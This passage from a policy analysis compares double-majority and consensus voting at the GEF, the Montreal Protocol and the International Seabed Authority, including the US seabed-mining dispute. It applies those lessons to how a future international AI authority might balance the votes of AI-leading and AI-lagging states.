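| Frontier models | Home states of a few developers | Someone must keep redefining the frontier |
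| Advanced chip production | South Korea and Taiwan, and perhaps the Netherlands for chip-making machines | A supplier may do little frontier AI development |
| Spending | States with large programmes, possibly including Gulf states | Governments can relabel other spending, and money may achieve little |

Even the ranking of China and the United States depends on the measure. Okolo and Raji report 2025 figures in which the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. They also cite figures in which China has 69.7 percent of AI patents and the United States has 14.2 percent. Patents are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. Counting data centres is better but still crude, because a small server room and a site with a hundred thousand AI chips each count as one.

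Computing power is probably the best main test. Inspectors can count chips, and a developer needs a great many of them to train a frontier model. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that frontier training costs will reach $1 billion by 2027, more than many states could afford. A test based on models would reflect AI capabilities more closely, but the authority would have to judge which models were good enough, and states would dispute its judgements.

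The authority would still have to decide whether to count computing power by location or by ownership. Suppose an American company builds a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If the authority counts by location, the Emirates might enter the leading bloc because of computing power it does not fully control. If it counts by ownership, the Emirates might remain a laggard even though it could cut off the data centre's electricity. The authority could count the computing power for both states, but the Emirates might then gain a vote in the leading bloc from a single foreign investment.

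Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but a list of member states would probably leave it out, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and it has no seat in the United Nations.

### How a threshold creates vetoes

The level of the threshold matters as much as the measure. In an invented example, six states have 60, 20, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing power, and no other state has more than 1 percent. The leading bloc would have six members with a threshold of 2 percent, three with a threshold of 5 percent, and two with a threshold of 10 percent.

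| Share needed for leading status | States in the leading bloc | Votes for a majority | Fewest that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 percent | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| More than 5 percent | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More than 10 percent | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2 percent, which the Seabed Authority uses for consumers, no single state could block a decision. With a threshold of 10 percent, the bloc would have only two members, and each would have a veto. A state with 6 percent would therefore want a threshold of 5 percent, which would let it block a decision together with one other state, while the two largest states would prefer 10 percent.

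An authority could avoid sorting states into blocs by copying the GEF but counting computing power instead of money. If it measured computing power by data centres and kept the GEF's 60 percent threshold, the United States could block any proposal alone, because it has almost half of the total and more than 40 percent would be enough to block. With a threshold of one half, the United States would fall just short of a veto, but only while its share stayed below half.

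### Fixed lists and moving thresholds

With a fixed list, every state knows which bloc it belongs to, and the authority avoids a dispute before each vote. But Article 5 and the 1995 investors' list show how long states can keep a position after the facts have changed. In AI, a list could be out of date within a few years, and by then the states that benefited from it would have enough votes to keep it.

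A threshold fixed as an absolute amount of computing power would go out of date in another way. If every state's computing power doubled each year, a state with a tenth of the required amount would reach the threshold in the fourth year, although its share of the world total had not changed. Eventually most states would count as leaders. A threshold based on shares would keep the bloc small, but a state could lose its status by growing more slowly than the others.

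The Seabed Authority reduces sudden changes by using five years of data and electing Council members for four-year terms. Its members for 2030 will hold seats based partly on figures from 2020 to 2024. That delay may be tolerable for copper, but it would be too long for AI. A state that went from nothing to 10 percent of world computing power in the fifth year would have a five-year average of only 2 percent. An AI authority would probably do better to recalculate the blocs every year or two from recent figures, and to keep them fixed between recalculations so that nobody could change the membership just before a vote.

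An AI authority would also need figures it could trust. The Seabed Authority takes its data on metals from customs and mining statistics that other bodies compile for other purposes. It relies on states themselves for investment figures, and most do not reply. An AI authority could compare states' declarations with chip makers' sales records and data centres' electricity use, but governments and companies would have commercial and military reasons to keep some of this information secret.

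States might exaggerate their computing power if leading status brought a vote in a small and powerful bloc, and hide it if that status brought inspections or payments. An authority could offset these motives by attaching both the vote and the obligations to leading status. A state that exaggerated would then have to pay more and admit more inspectors, while one that hid its chips would lose its vote among the leaders. Article 5 status lacks this balance because it brings later deadlines, access to money and a vote in the larger bloc, so a country that has outgrown it gains almost nothing by giving it up.

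## What a voting rule does when votes are hardly ever taken

Sorting states into blocs determines in which bloc each state's vote counts, but members of all three bodies nearly always reach agreement without a vote. The blocking minorities calculated so far would apply to votes that are hardly ever held. They could still matter if delegates bargain with those numbers in mind.

### The voting records

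The GEF's Council took no formal vote between its restructuring in 1994 and 2004, according to Jakobeit, and still had not taken one by 2013. The record since then is less certain, but a meeting in June 2025 illustrates how the Council deals with objections. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the GEF Council* (2025) describes members considering a package of 14 projects and programmes worth $190.9 million. Many worried that a few agencies were getting too much of the money, and one was concerned about projects in a country that was not eligible for development aid. The Council approved the whole package, subject to the comments made at the meeting and any that members sent in writing by 3 July.

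The parties to the Montreal Protocol have apparently never voted on an adjustment. The Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund also made its decisions by consensus up to 2004. Jakobeit wrote that the worries each side had voiced before the fund was created proved largely irrelevant once it was running.

The Seabed Authority's record is the hardest to establish, because it keeps no verbatim or summary records of its meetings. The official accounts are the statements of each body's president and the Secretary-General's annual reports, according to a guide to the Authority's documents (International Seabed Authority, 2022). *Structure and Functioning* (International Seabed Authority, 2022) states that the Authority's bodies have taken "most actions" by consensus, so some may have been put to a vote. In March 2026, the Council approved all six contract extensions that the Commission had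 recommended earlier that year (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

Much of the bargaining happens in private. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many members and observers were dismayed when the Council, in the last hour of its July 2026 session, adopted several decisions that members had discussed only in closed informal meetings.

### Counting votes that nobody casts

Ngaire Woods, a scholar of international institutions, argued in 1998 that the GEF would reach consensus through informal tallies of "would-be" votes. In the passage Jakobeit quotes, she expected members to judge from the opinions voiced around the table who would win a vote.

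A voting rule can change what members agree on even when they don't vote. Suppose Council members representing 80 of the GEF's 186 states object to a proposal. Under the GEF's rule, 75 states can block a proposal, so the supporters know they would lose a vote and have to change the text. If a simple majority of states were enough, the 80 would lose a vote, and the supporters could offer them much less.

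Defenders of the World Bank's consensus procedure say that it lets a minority win on the strength of its arguments. Jakobeit accepted that a good chair will include some of the minority's points in the "sense of the meeting", but he thought that the majority's view prevails in the end because everyone knows how the votes are distributed. If he was right, consensus at the Bank favours the industrialised shareholders who would win a vote, while consensus at the Global Environment Facility has to satisfy both donors and recipients.

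The GEF's chairmen preferred to cite the economist John Maynard Keynes. In a 1943 note about the planned International Monetary Fund, Keynes wrote that "voting power is not likely to prove important", and that an organisation that began voting on everything would soon break down. Even if he was right about the breakdown, voting power could still matter. Members who can all predict the result of a vote have little reason to hold one, but the prediction may still determine what they settle for.

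How much the tally matters depends on how much harm forcing a vote would do. Suppose a proposal would benefit its supporters by 10 units, and a vote would harm them by 2 units through delay and ill will. Opponents who would lose the vote can hold out for concessions worth up to 2, because the supporters would rather vote than give up more. Opponents with enough votes to block the proposal can hold out for up to 10. If a vote would instead harm the supporters by 12, they would never call one, and a single objector could demand as much as a blocking minority. The organisation would then require unanimity in practice, whatever its written rule.

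Holding a vote at the GEF is fairly difficult. Woods called the machinery "rather cumbersome", and there is a six-month wait before a vote. Small groups of objectors therefore probably have more leverage there than the 60 percent thresholds alone would give them.

### Other reasons for agreement

Members may also agree because they want similar things. Most GEF decisions distribute grants, and the June 2025 package covered projects in 35 countries. The Council also approved the package in a single decision, so a member could not have blocked one project without holding up the other 13.

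Donors' control of the money may be another reason. The same meeting came just as donors were starting talks on the next funding round, which many people expected to be difficult, so recipients had good reason not to antagonise them, whatever the voting rule.

The important choices may instead come earlier. Jakobeit pointed out that people usually settle the key questions when they define a problem and set the agenda. The GEF's Council meets only twice a year and has the conventions' guidance to follow, so its members may first see a proposal when there is little left to change. The World Bank's directors meet continuously and could in theory influence a decision while staff are still forming it, but even there, five committees settled many matters before the full board met.

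These explanations can all be partly true. They do differ in who should get concessions during a negotiation.

| Main reason for consensus | Who should get concessions |
|---|---|
| Members count would-be votes | Groups large enough to block, much more than groups slightly too small |
| Members share interests | Hardly anyone, because few object |
| Donors control the money | Large donors, even without enough votes to block |
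| Voting is cumbersome | Any persistent objector, however few its votes |
| Others settled the agenda earlier | Whoever shaped the draft before the meeting |

To test this, a researcher would need successive drafts of many decisions and a record of who objected to each. The most useful cases would be close to a threshold. If the GEF's members regularly conceded much more to 80 objecting recipients than to 70, although neither group contributed much money, the voting rule would be the most likely reason. If concessions grew gradually with the number of objectors, that would be weaker evidence, because larger groups are harder to ignore under any rule.

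A change of voting rule within one organisation would also help show what the rule does, if little else changed at the same time. The GEF's 1994 reform is a poor test because much else about the fund changed with it.

Comparing the three institutions cannot settle what effect a voting rule has when votes are rare. They differ in size, subject and funding as well as in their voting rules, so several explanations fit each one. All three also tell their members to seek consensus first, so there is no freely voting body to compare them with. Proposals that would fail are unlikely to be put forward, so even a complete record of adopted decisions would omit many cases in which a blocking right mattered.

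### What larger comparisons add

Blake and Payton's dataset of voting rules in intergovernmental organisations allows comparisons across many more bodies. Researchers can use it to study which rules states choose and to find organisations that are similar except in how they vote. But they cannot tell from the formal rules alone how often members use them.

Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed about 1,000 delegates and found that they tended to rate organisations with consensus rules as worse at dealing with the problems they were meant to solve. This fits the common worry that consensus gives too much power to the least willing member.

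The survey measured delegates' opinions, which may differ from what their organisations achieved. Delegates who sit through slow meetings may underrate the results. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since states are likely to insist on consensus where they disagree most, and those problems are hard to solve under any rule. The Montreal Protocol is at least a partial exception, because its parties have repeatedly tightened limits by consensus. But they could have voted instead, which may have made the last objectors easier to persuade.

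### A right to block without experts

A delegation can use a blocking right well only if it notices that a proposal would hurt it, can explain why, and finds allies in time. Jakobeit, who spoke to staff at the GEF and the World Bank, reported that some Council members from developing countries lacked the technical knowledge or the interest to do this. To be effective, members needed money, intensive preparation and good support staff, and frequent changes of personnel made this harder. Environmental groups, which could attend the Council's meetings, often helped.

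The World Bank had a more extreme version of the problem. Two of its directors together represented 46 sub-Saharan African countries, and in late 2003 its members agreed to set up a trust fund for policy advice and research support for those directors. A second majority for developing countries would have given the two directors more power to block decisions without giving them more time to read the proposals.

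At the Seabed Authority, expertise matters most in the Legal and Technical Commission, because the Council finds it so difficult to reject a plan of work that the Commission recommends. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in 2026 that the fund that helps members from developing countries attend the Commission and the Finance Committee is repeatedly overdrawn. A state whose expert cannot attend may therefore lose its best chance to influence a plan, and a seat on the Council would only partly make up for that.

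Some members risk losing their right to vote. The Finance Committee reported that 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions, and that six of them had never paid. The Law of the Sea Convention provides for suspending voting rights in such cases. Members can ask for an exemption if circumstances beyond their control prevented them from paying, but in 2026 the Assembly decided that they must apply at least six weeks before the Finance Committee meets.

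A shortage of experts limits what a delegation can obtain more than what it can stop. Any state can object to a text or ask for more time. To get a concession in return for dropping its objection, it has to know which clause to change and what the other side could accept. Even well-staffed delegations sometimes run out of time. In July 2026 Singapore complained that a draft request for a legal opinion from the Law of the Sea tribunal had arrived too late for members to refine the questions. A delegation of one or two people, following several negotiations at once, would have had even less chance to refine them.

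### The environmental policy that never reached a vote

Even in the Seabed Authority's Assembly, which has no chambers, a few states have been able to hold up proposals with broad support. The clearest example is a general policy for protecting the marine environment, which Chile promoted. Its supporters wanted it to guide everything the Authority does, beyond the environmental clauses in the mining code.

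In 2023 members could not agree to put the policy on the agenda. In 2024 Chile proposed a draft, but China, Saudi Arabia, the African group and others objected that it was unclear and that the Council should decide the matter. Chile withdrew the draft, although its delegate believed a majority of states supported it, according to The Star's *Opponents of deep sea mining suffer major setback* (2024).

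By July 2025 Chile was asking only for work on a policy to begin. Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Jamaica, Palau and others supported this request (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *2nd Part of the 30th Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*, 2025). China, India and Russia wanted to finish the mining regulations first. Argentina, Italy and Singapore insisted that the Assembly could act only after the Council made a recommendation. The Assembly again failed to reach consensus, and the Bulletin's account of the July 2026 session includes no separate debate on the policy.

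The rules did allow a vote once efforts at consensus had failed. According to the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*, a substantive proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the members taking part in the session. In 2025, 83 members attended the Assembly. If all of them had voted, Chile would have needed 56 votes, and any 28 members could have blocked its proposal. Even if many had abstained, Chile would still have needed at least 42 votes.

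Chile's majority in 2024 may therefore have been too small, but nobody counted it, so it is impossible to know. If Chile had the support of more than half of the members but less than two thirds, it would have lost a vote, and Woods's theory would predict that the draft would be withdrawn. If it had two thirds, it could have won a vote, and the policy failed because of the habit of consensus.

A vote in 2025 might not have been valid anyway. The Assembly's quorum is a majority of its members, which was then 86, and only 83 attended. In 2026, 85 of 172 members were present, two short of a quorum. The Assembly still approved a budget and elected Council members that year, presumably because nobody insisted on a count. An opponent facing defeat would have had a strong reason to insist on one, so low attendance can turn a two-thirds rule into something close to unanimity. States with a direct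 stake in mining are probably the most likely to attend.

The argument about which body should act was also about who could block the policy. Opponents needed a third of the votes in the Assembly, whereas three members of a small chamber would be enough in the Council. China, Italy, Japan and Russia, which made up the consumers' chamber in 2026, had all resisted the proposal or its timing the year before, though Italy's objection was about procedure. The opponents had some legal basis for preferring the Council, since the 1994 Agreement, as reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, has the Assembly set general policies "in collaboration with the Council". Chile's supporters replied that the Assembly was the supreme body and could start the work itself.

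Consensus is more plausibly to blame for another stalled item, a general review of how the Authority works. The Convention requires one every five years, but the Authority has completed only one, in 2017. In July 2025 sixteen states and the African group spoke in favour of a new review. The Bulletin names only China and Japan as opposing it, because they wanted the mining regulations to come first. The Assembly postponed the review for a year. In 2026 India and Russia joined the opponents, nobody had prepared a draft decision, and the Assembly postponed it again.

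## States that refuse to join, withdraw or stop paying

China and Russia could help delay Chile's environmental policy because they belong to the Seabed Authority. The United States does not belong, so it has no vote there and the Authority's decisions do not bind it. A double majority can protect members from an organisation's decisions, but not from what non-members do. Three investors on the Council could block a proposal to close part of the Pacific to mining, but if a non-member licensed a mine in the same area, all 36 Council members could object without stopping it.

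### An unused seat

If the United States joined and took up its reserved seat among the consumers, it could block an ordinary decision with two allies in that group. It would need only one ally there to prevent the rejection of an American company's plan of work that the Commission had recommended, and it could hold up the mining code by itself.

These rights are less useful to a government that wants mining to start soon. A company would first need the Commission's recommendation, and probably a finished code, which any other Council member can also delay. Outside the Authority, an American company needs approval from only one agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

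NOAA's power comes from the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Congress meant the Act to apply only until a treaty regulated mining in international waters, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The treaty took effect in 1994, but the United States never ratified it, so the Act still applies. Ratification would need the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, 34 can keep the country out, whatever voting rules the Council adopts.

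For three decades, the United States lost little by staying outside, because nobody was mining the seabed commercially. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, last updated in July 2026, lists no permits for commercial mining and only two exploration licences, both dating from 1984 and now held by Lockheed Martin.

### The Metals Company's American application

The Metals Company had worked through the Authority for years. Two of its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts there: NORI, which Nauru sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. In March 2025, near the end of their meeting, Council delegates learned that an American subsidiary, TMC USA, planned to apply for permission to mine under American law. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin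 reported.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, and TMC USA applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. TMC USA announced such an application the next day, according to a press release that Greenpeace (2026) cites, and enlarged the area to about 65,000 square kilometres. Three days earlier, NORI, which belongs to the same corporate group, had asked the Authority to extend its exploration contract, so the group was seeking rights from both the United States and the Authority in the same week.

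TMC USA amended its application in March. In August, in NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), the agency announced that the application contained all the required information. That finding concerned the paperwork and did not approve the mine. Several steps remained:

1. The public could comment until 19 October, according to WorkBoat, a trade publication.
2. NOAA then decides whether to certify the application, after assessing the company's finances, technology and plans.
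3. Within 180 days of certification, unless NOAA extends the period, it proposes terms for the licence and the permit and publishes a draft study of the environmental effects, according to the Environmental Law Institute.
4. After the public has commented on the draft, NOAA completes the study and decides whether to issue the licence and the permit.

On 9 November the company said it expected a NOAA decision by mid-December. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) described this as a decision on the licence and permit application. Given the remaining steps, it is more likely to be the decision on certification. The company expected the whole process to last until early 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

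NOAA has already certified a TMC USA application for exploration only, apparently a separate one that the company filed in 2025. Two conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had unlawfully withheld the relevant documents from the public. Other companies have applied too. By October 2026, the areas claimed under the American system were comparable in size to those licensed by the Authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). But a claim does not allow a company to mine.

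### Mining in American waters

The United States is also promoting mining on the seabed within its own jurisdiction, where a different law and a different agency apply.

| | International seabed | US federal waters |
|---|---|---|
| American law | Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act | Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act |
| American agency | NOAA | Department of the Interior |
| Does the Authority have jurisdiction over mining by its members? | Yes | No |
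| Position in November 2026 | TMC USA was awaiting a decision | The government auctioned two leases off American Samoa |

The auction took place on 19 November. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for leases covering about 127,500 square kilometres. That is about $47 per square kilometre. The winner can map the seabed and carry out environmental surveys but needs further approvals before it can mine, according to the campaign group Seas At Risk in *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026).

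Shortly before the auction, a federal judge had faulted the government's review of the risks to protected species because it considered only the preliminary effects of the sale and did not try to assess what would follow, according to Williams's *Federal judge rules against administration in American Samoa seabed mining lease* (2026). A court reached a similar conclusion later that month about a sale planned near the Mariana Islands, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court* (2026).

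These leases would fall outside the Authority's control even if the United States joined, so they are not evidence that its voting rules have failed. TMC USA's application is evidence that they have, because it covers seabed that the Authority is supposed to regulate.

### The Authority's inquiry and NORI's lawsuit

The Authority has contracts with NORI and TOML but not with TMC USA. After the American application, the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate possible breaches by contractors. It also insisted on due process, including a real opportunity for the contractors and their sponsoring states to respond, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Greenpeace urged the Authority to find out how far NORI, TOML and their subcontractors were involved in TMC USA's application, and to consider enforcement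 if it found a breach.

In June 2026 NORI sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It asked the judges to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. NORI argued that the Authority had no lawful procedural basis for singling it out as a contractor that needed "specific attention". TOML brought a parallel case. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases.

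On 18 July the Chamber issued orders on provisional measures, which give guidance on how the Authority should use its discretion while the cases continue. In these orders, the Chamber did not decide whether the Authority treated the companies unlawfully or whether the companies broke their contracts. Two days later, the Council extended NORI's contract.

If the Authority cancelled NORI's contract, TMC USA could still mine the same area under an American permit, and the Authority would have one fewer contract with which to influence the group. But NORI's efforts to keep the contract suggest that it is still valuable. It could serve as a fallback if the American permit fails, and it gives NORI exclusive rights that the Authority's members recognise.

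Authority members unanimously defended the Law of the Sea Convention in July 2026 and reaffirmed that the Authority alone should regulate mining on the international seabed. They also discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on activities outside the Convention. Such an opinion would not bind the United States, but it might discourage investors, or companies based in member states, from taking part in TMC USA's project.

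### Why states joined the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* used trade restrictions to discourage states from staying outside it. Article 4 required them to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting these chemicals to non-parties in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties, although a party that objected to the list was exempt. And they promised not to give new subsidies, aid or credit for exports of equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals.

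The way consumption is calculated added to the pressure. Suppose a party makes 100 tonnes of a controlled chemical and exports 20. If the buyer is another party, the exporter's consumption is 80 tonnes. If the buyer is a non-party, it is 100 tonnes, because since 1993 exports to non-parties have not been subtracted. Selling to a non-party therefore used up the exporter's own allowance, even for chemicals whose export the parties had not yet banned.

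A small country that imported all its CFCs would have had to find a supplier among the remaining non-parties. A country that exported refrigerators containing CFCs could have lost many of its customers. The bans threatened a large country that made CFCs for its own market less, but joining also gave developing countries access to the Multilateral Fund. Article 10 requires the fund to meet all "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. For example, if a factory would cost $10 million to build with CFC technology and $12 million with a substitute, the incremental cost is $2 million. The meaning of "agreed" can be disputed, because the parties decide which kinds of cost qualify.

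The trade limits could work because the members made up most of the market. The Protocol could take effect only once its members accounted for two thirds of 1986 world consumption, so the states outside had at most a third. A non-party could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the Protocol's own limits, but it would then have had a member's obligations without a vote or access to the fund.

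Every state eventually joined, but it is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, soon after the parties created the fund, which suggests that the money mattered. But the timing also fits the trade limits, since the import ban had started only in 1990 and the export ban was due in 1993. Developing countries also gained a separate majority in 1990, and scientific evidence of the damage was growing. This combination worked, but the membership record does not show which parts were necessary.

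The Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with states that have not accepted its controls begins only in 2033, yet most parties to the Montreal Protocol have already ratified the amendment. Some may have been preparing for the ban, but such a distant trade limit is unlikely to be the only reason.

The trade limits also discourage withdrawal. A state can leave with a year's notice, but it then faces the same bans as any other non-party. If it rejoins, it must immediately accept the obligations that apply to existing parties in its position, so it cannot get an easier schedule by staying away.

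States can also leave the Law of the Sea Convention with a year's notice, but they face no comparable trade ban. The Convention forbids its parties to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, but it does not set out a ban on importing the metal. Even if the members agreed on one, TMC USA could still sell to American buyers, and the US government is promoting seabed mining partly to secure the country's supply.

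### Donors that pay less

A member can also withhold money without leaving. Donors initially pledged $3.9 billion for the latest funding round of the Global Environment Facility, according to the IISD. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin put the previous round at $5.33 billion, including about $4.66 billion in donors' own contributions. The new pledges are 27 percent below the previous total and 16 percent below what donors themselves contributed. Unless donors pledge more, this will be the smallest round, even before adjusting for inflation, since the fourth, which raised $3.13 billion.

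A total doesn't show which donors gave less or why, but no Council vote could have made them give more. If the United States pledged nothing to a later round, for example, the other members could not vote to make it pay, and it would keep most of its voting weight.

Suppose a donor with 14 percent of all contributions objects to a $100 million programme. To block it in a formal vote, the donor needs allies with more than 26 percent of contributions. If it cannot find them, it can reduce its next pledge by $100 million. This saves the donor money but does not stop the programme, which the Council may already have funded. Unlike a blocking vote, which stops one decision, the cut affects many projects that the GEF would have financed next, including some that the donor likes.

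Withholding contributions is therefore a cruder form of protection, but a state can do it without allies, even where contributions are supposed to be compulsory. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties set each donor's percentage of the Multilateral Fund's budget by the fund's double majority. They can set a donor's share over its objections, but they have no way to collect the money if it refuses to pay. Members of the Seabed Authority can lose their votes if they fall two years behind with their contributions, but this deters only states that value their votes.

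Most recipients pay nothing, so they cannot protect themselves by paying less, but they can refuse to cooperate. The Multilateral Fund can spend money on a project only if the country that benefits agrees, and any recipient can decline a GEF grant. Refusing protects a country from unwanted projects at home but does not help it get more money.

### Did the 1994 concessions work?

The 1994 concessions on the Seabed Authority can be seen as a failure. Negotiators gave investors a chamber of their own and entitled the United States to a seat among the consumers, but the United States still stayed out. More than 30 years later, it is processing applications to mine seabed that the Authority regulates. On this view, developing countries gave up much of their voting power without getting the United States, the state they most needed, to join.

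But enough early investors and developed states consented to the Agreement for it to take effect in 1996. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan sat in the Council's three small chambers in 2026. Almost every large industrial economy except the United States now belongs to the Authority.

The evidence better supports the second reading as an account of membership, but it does not show that the chambers persuaded these states. The same Agreement removed the rules on finance, production and technology that developed countries disliked. No state was offered the chambers without these other concessions, so the chambers' effect cannot be separated from theirs.

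Blocking rights may have encouraged The Metals Company to leave for the American system. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (Research Institute for Sustainability, 2026) reports that any Council member can delay the mining code and that negotiations will continue into 2027. This gives a company that has spent years exploring a strong reason to look elsewhere. But the delay can't be the whole explanation, because the company also needed a government willing to license it, and the Trump administration was unusually eager.

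The effect of one state's absence depends on what that state can do alone. A small country that kept using CFCs would have done limited damage to the ozone layer. But one government and one company could start a seabed mining industry that the Authority's members have not agreed to allow. If TMC USA begins mining profitably, members such as Japan and South Korea, which have their own interests in seabed minerals, will have to decide whether keeping their Council seats is worth waiting for a mining code.

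## Could separate majorities protect AI-leading and AI-lagging states from each other?

An AI authority would have little to regulate without the United States and China, so its terms would have to be acceptable to both. It would also need many lagging states, because a developer could otherwise move to a country outside its rules. Separate majorities could make joining safer for both blocs by protecting each from some, but not all, of the dangers it fears.

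### What each bloc fears

Leading states have reason to worry that other members will vote to limit their AI development or make them share its benefits, since published proposals include both kinds of measure. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one international body be allowed to develop advanced AI, and that it distribute the benefits among its members. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes licences for risky models, a joint laboratory for riskier ones, and ways to tax and redistribute the gains from AI. These measures would burden states with large AI companies the most.

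Lagging states worry that a few countries will write the rules. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" must not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that China's premier, Li Qiang, had earlier warned developing countries of an AI "monopoly". But China is itself a leader in AI, and Li was promoting a new Chinese-led organisation when he gave the warning.

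A safety rule can lock in the advantage of states that lead in AI. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs (the computations that produce AI models) above 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level, and people could keep using them under the treaty. A state that had no such model could no longer train one. It could still download those released openly, but not its rivals' private models.

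Lagging states also have reason to fear too few rules. An engineered disease or an AI system that escapes human control could harm countries that had no part in developing the technology. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that decisions about risks to all of humanity should therefore go through a globally representative process.

A lagging state may want both strict limits on dangerous models and quick access to useful ones. During talks in 2025 on new UN bodies for AI, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said it could not support the draft. It wanted the text to give more priority to helping developing countries shape their own AI policies (Global Partners Digital, 2025). Rahimi-Midani (2025) complained in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* that the final text acknowledged the gap in capabilities but left solutions for later.

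### The United States outvoted, 117 to 2

The UN General Assembly adopted that text by consensus in August 2025, creating a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). In February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

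The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. According to AP (2026), Guterres said the panel would let states take part on an equal footing regardless of their technological capacity.

In this vote, a leading state did lose to a large majority, but little was at stake. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report. It cannot limit a country's computing power or make a company share a model.

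Separate majorities would probably not have changed the result. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. In a leading bloc of ten that included several of those allies, the United States would have lost again. If the bloc had contained only China and the United States, it would have split one to one. The appointments would then have failed under the Montreal Protocol's rule, because one vote out of two is not a majority, but passed under the Seabed Authority's rule, because no majority opposed them.

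No voting rule could have met the American objection that the UN should not deal with AI at all. A better rule might attract a state that fears losing votes, but only if that state accepts the organisation's purpose.

### How AI proposals count votes

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, doesn't separate leaders from laggards. Its council must seek consensus first. If that fails, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, as Magliveras (2026) explains. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, without the United States. Two thirds of the members make a quorum, so at a meeting of 25, as few as 17 could outvote China. (For the 29 founders, Magliveras puts the number at 13, but two thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.)

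China has little to fear from an equal vote in WAICO, because the organization is mainly for cooperation, training and common standards, and most other members have limited AI capabilities. China's acceptance of an equal vote there therefore does not show that AI-leading states can do without protection. SESEC considers it an open question whether the members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

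In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended a similar rule for a council of 40 states that would approve the panel's annual report. The council would aim for consensus. If it couldn't reach one, approval would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 states voted, with no separate count for any bloc.

The draft superintelligence treaty would give most power to an executive council that initially consists of China and the United States. The two would decide by consensus, so each could block the other. Inspectors from both would also have to give written approval for any training run above 10²² operations. The council could invite other states to its discussions, but they would have no vote unless they negotiated seats. This arrangement requires separate consent from two blocs of one state each. It protects the two leading powers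 from each other but gives lagging states no way to block what those two agree on.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a more elaborate rule for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Votes would be allocated according to shares of equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and eight other founding members 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that followed the project's rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other states, companies and individuals.

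Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need a double majority of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the nine founders. Any four founders could block a major decision, even if they owned only about 7 percent of the equity.

The count of founders might become the only real check on the United States. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only the remaining equity, the American share of the vote would rise from 52 to 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. But MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves out the count of founders, so in that case the United States could make even major decisions alone.

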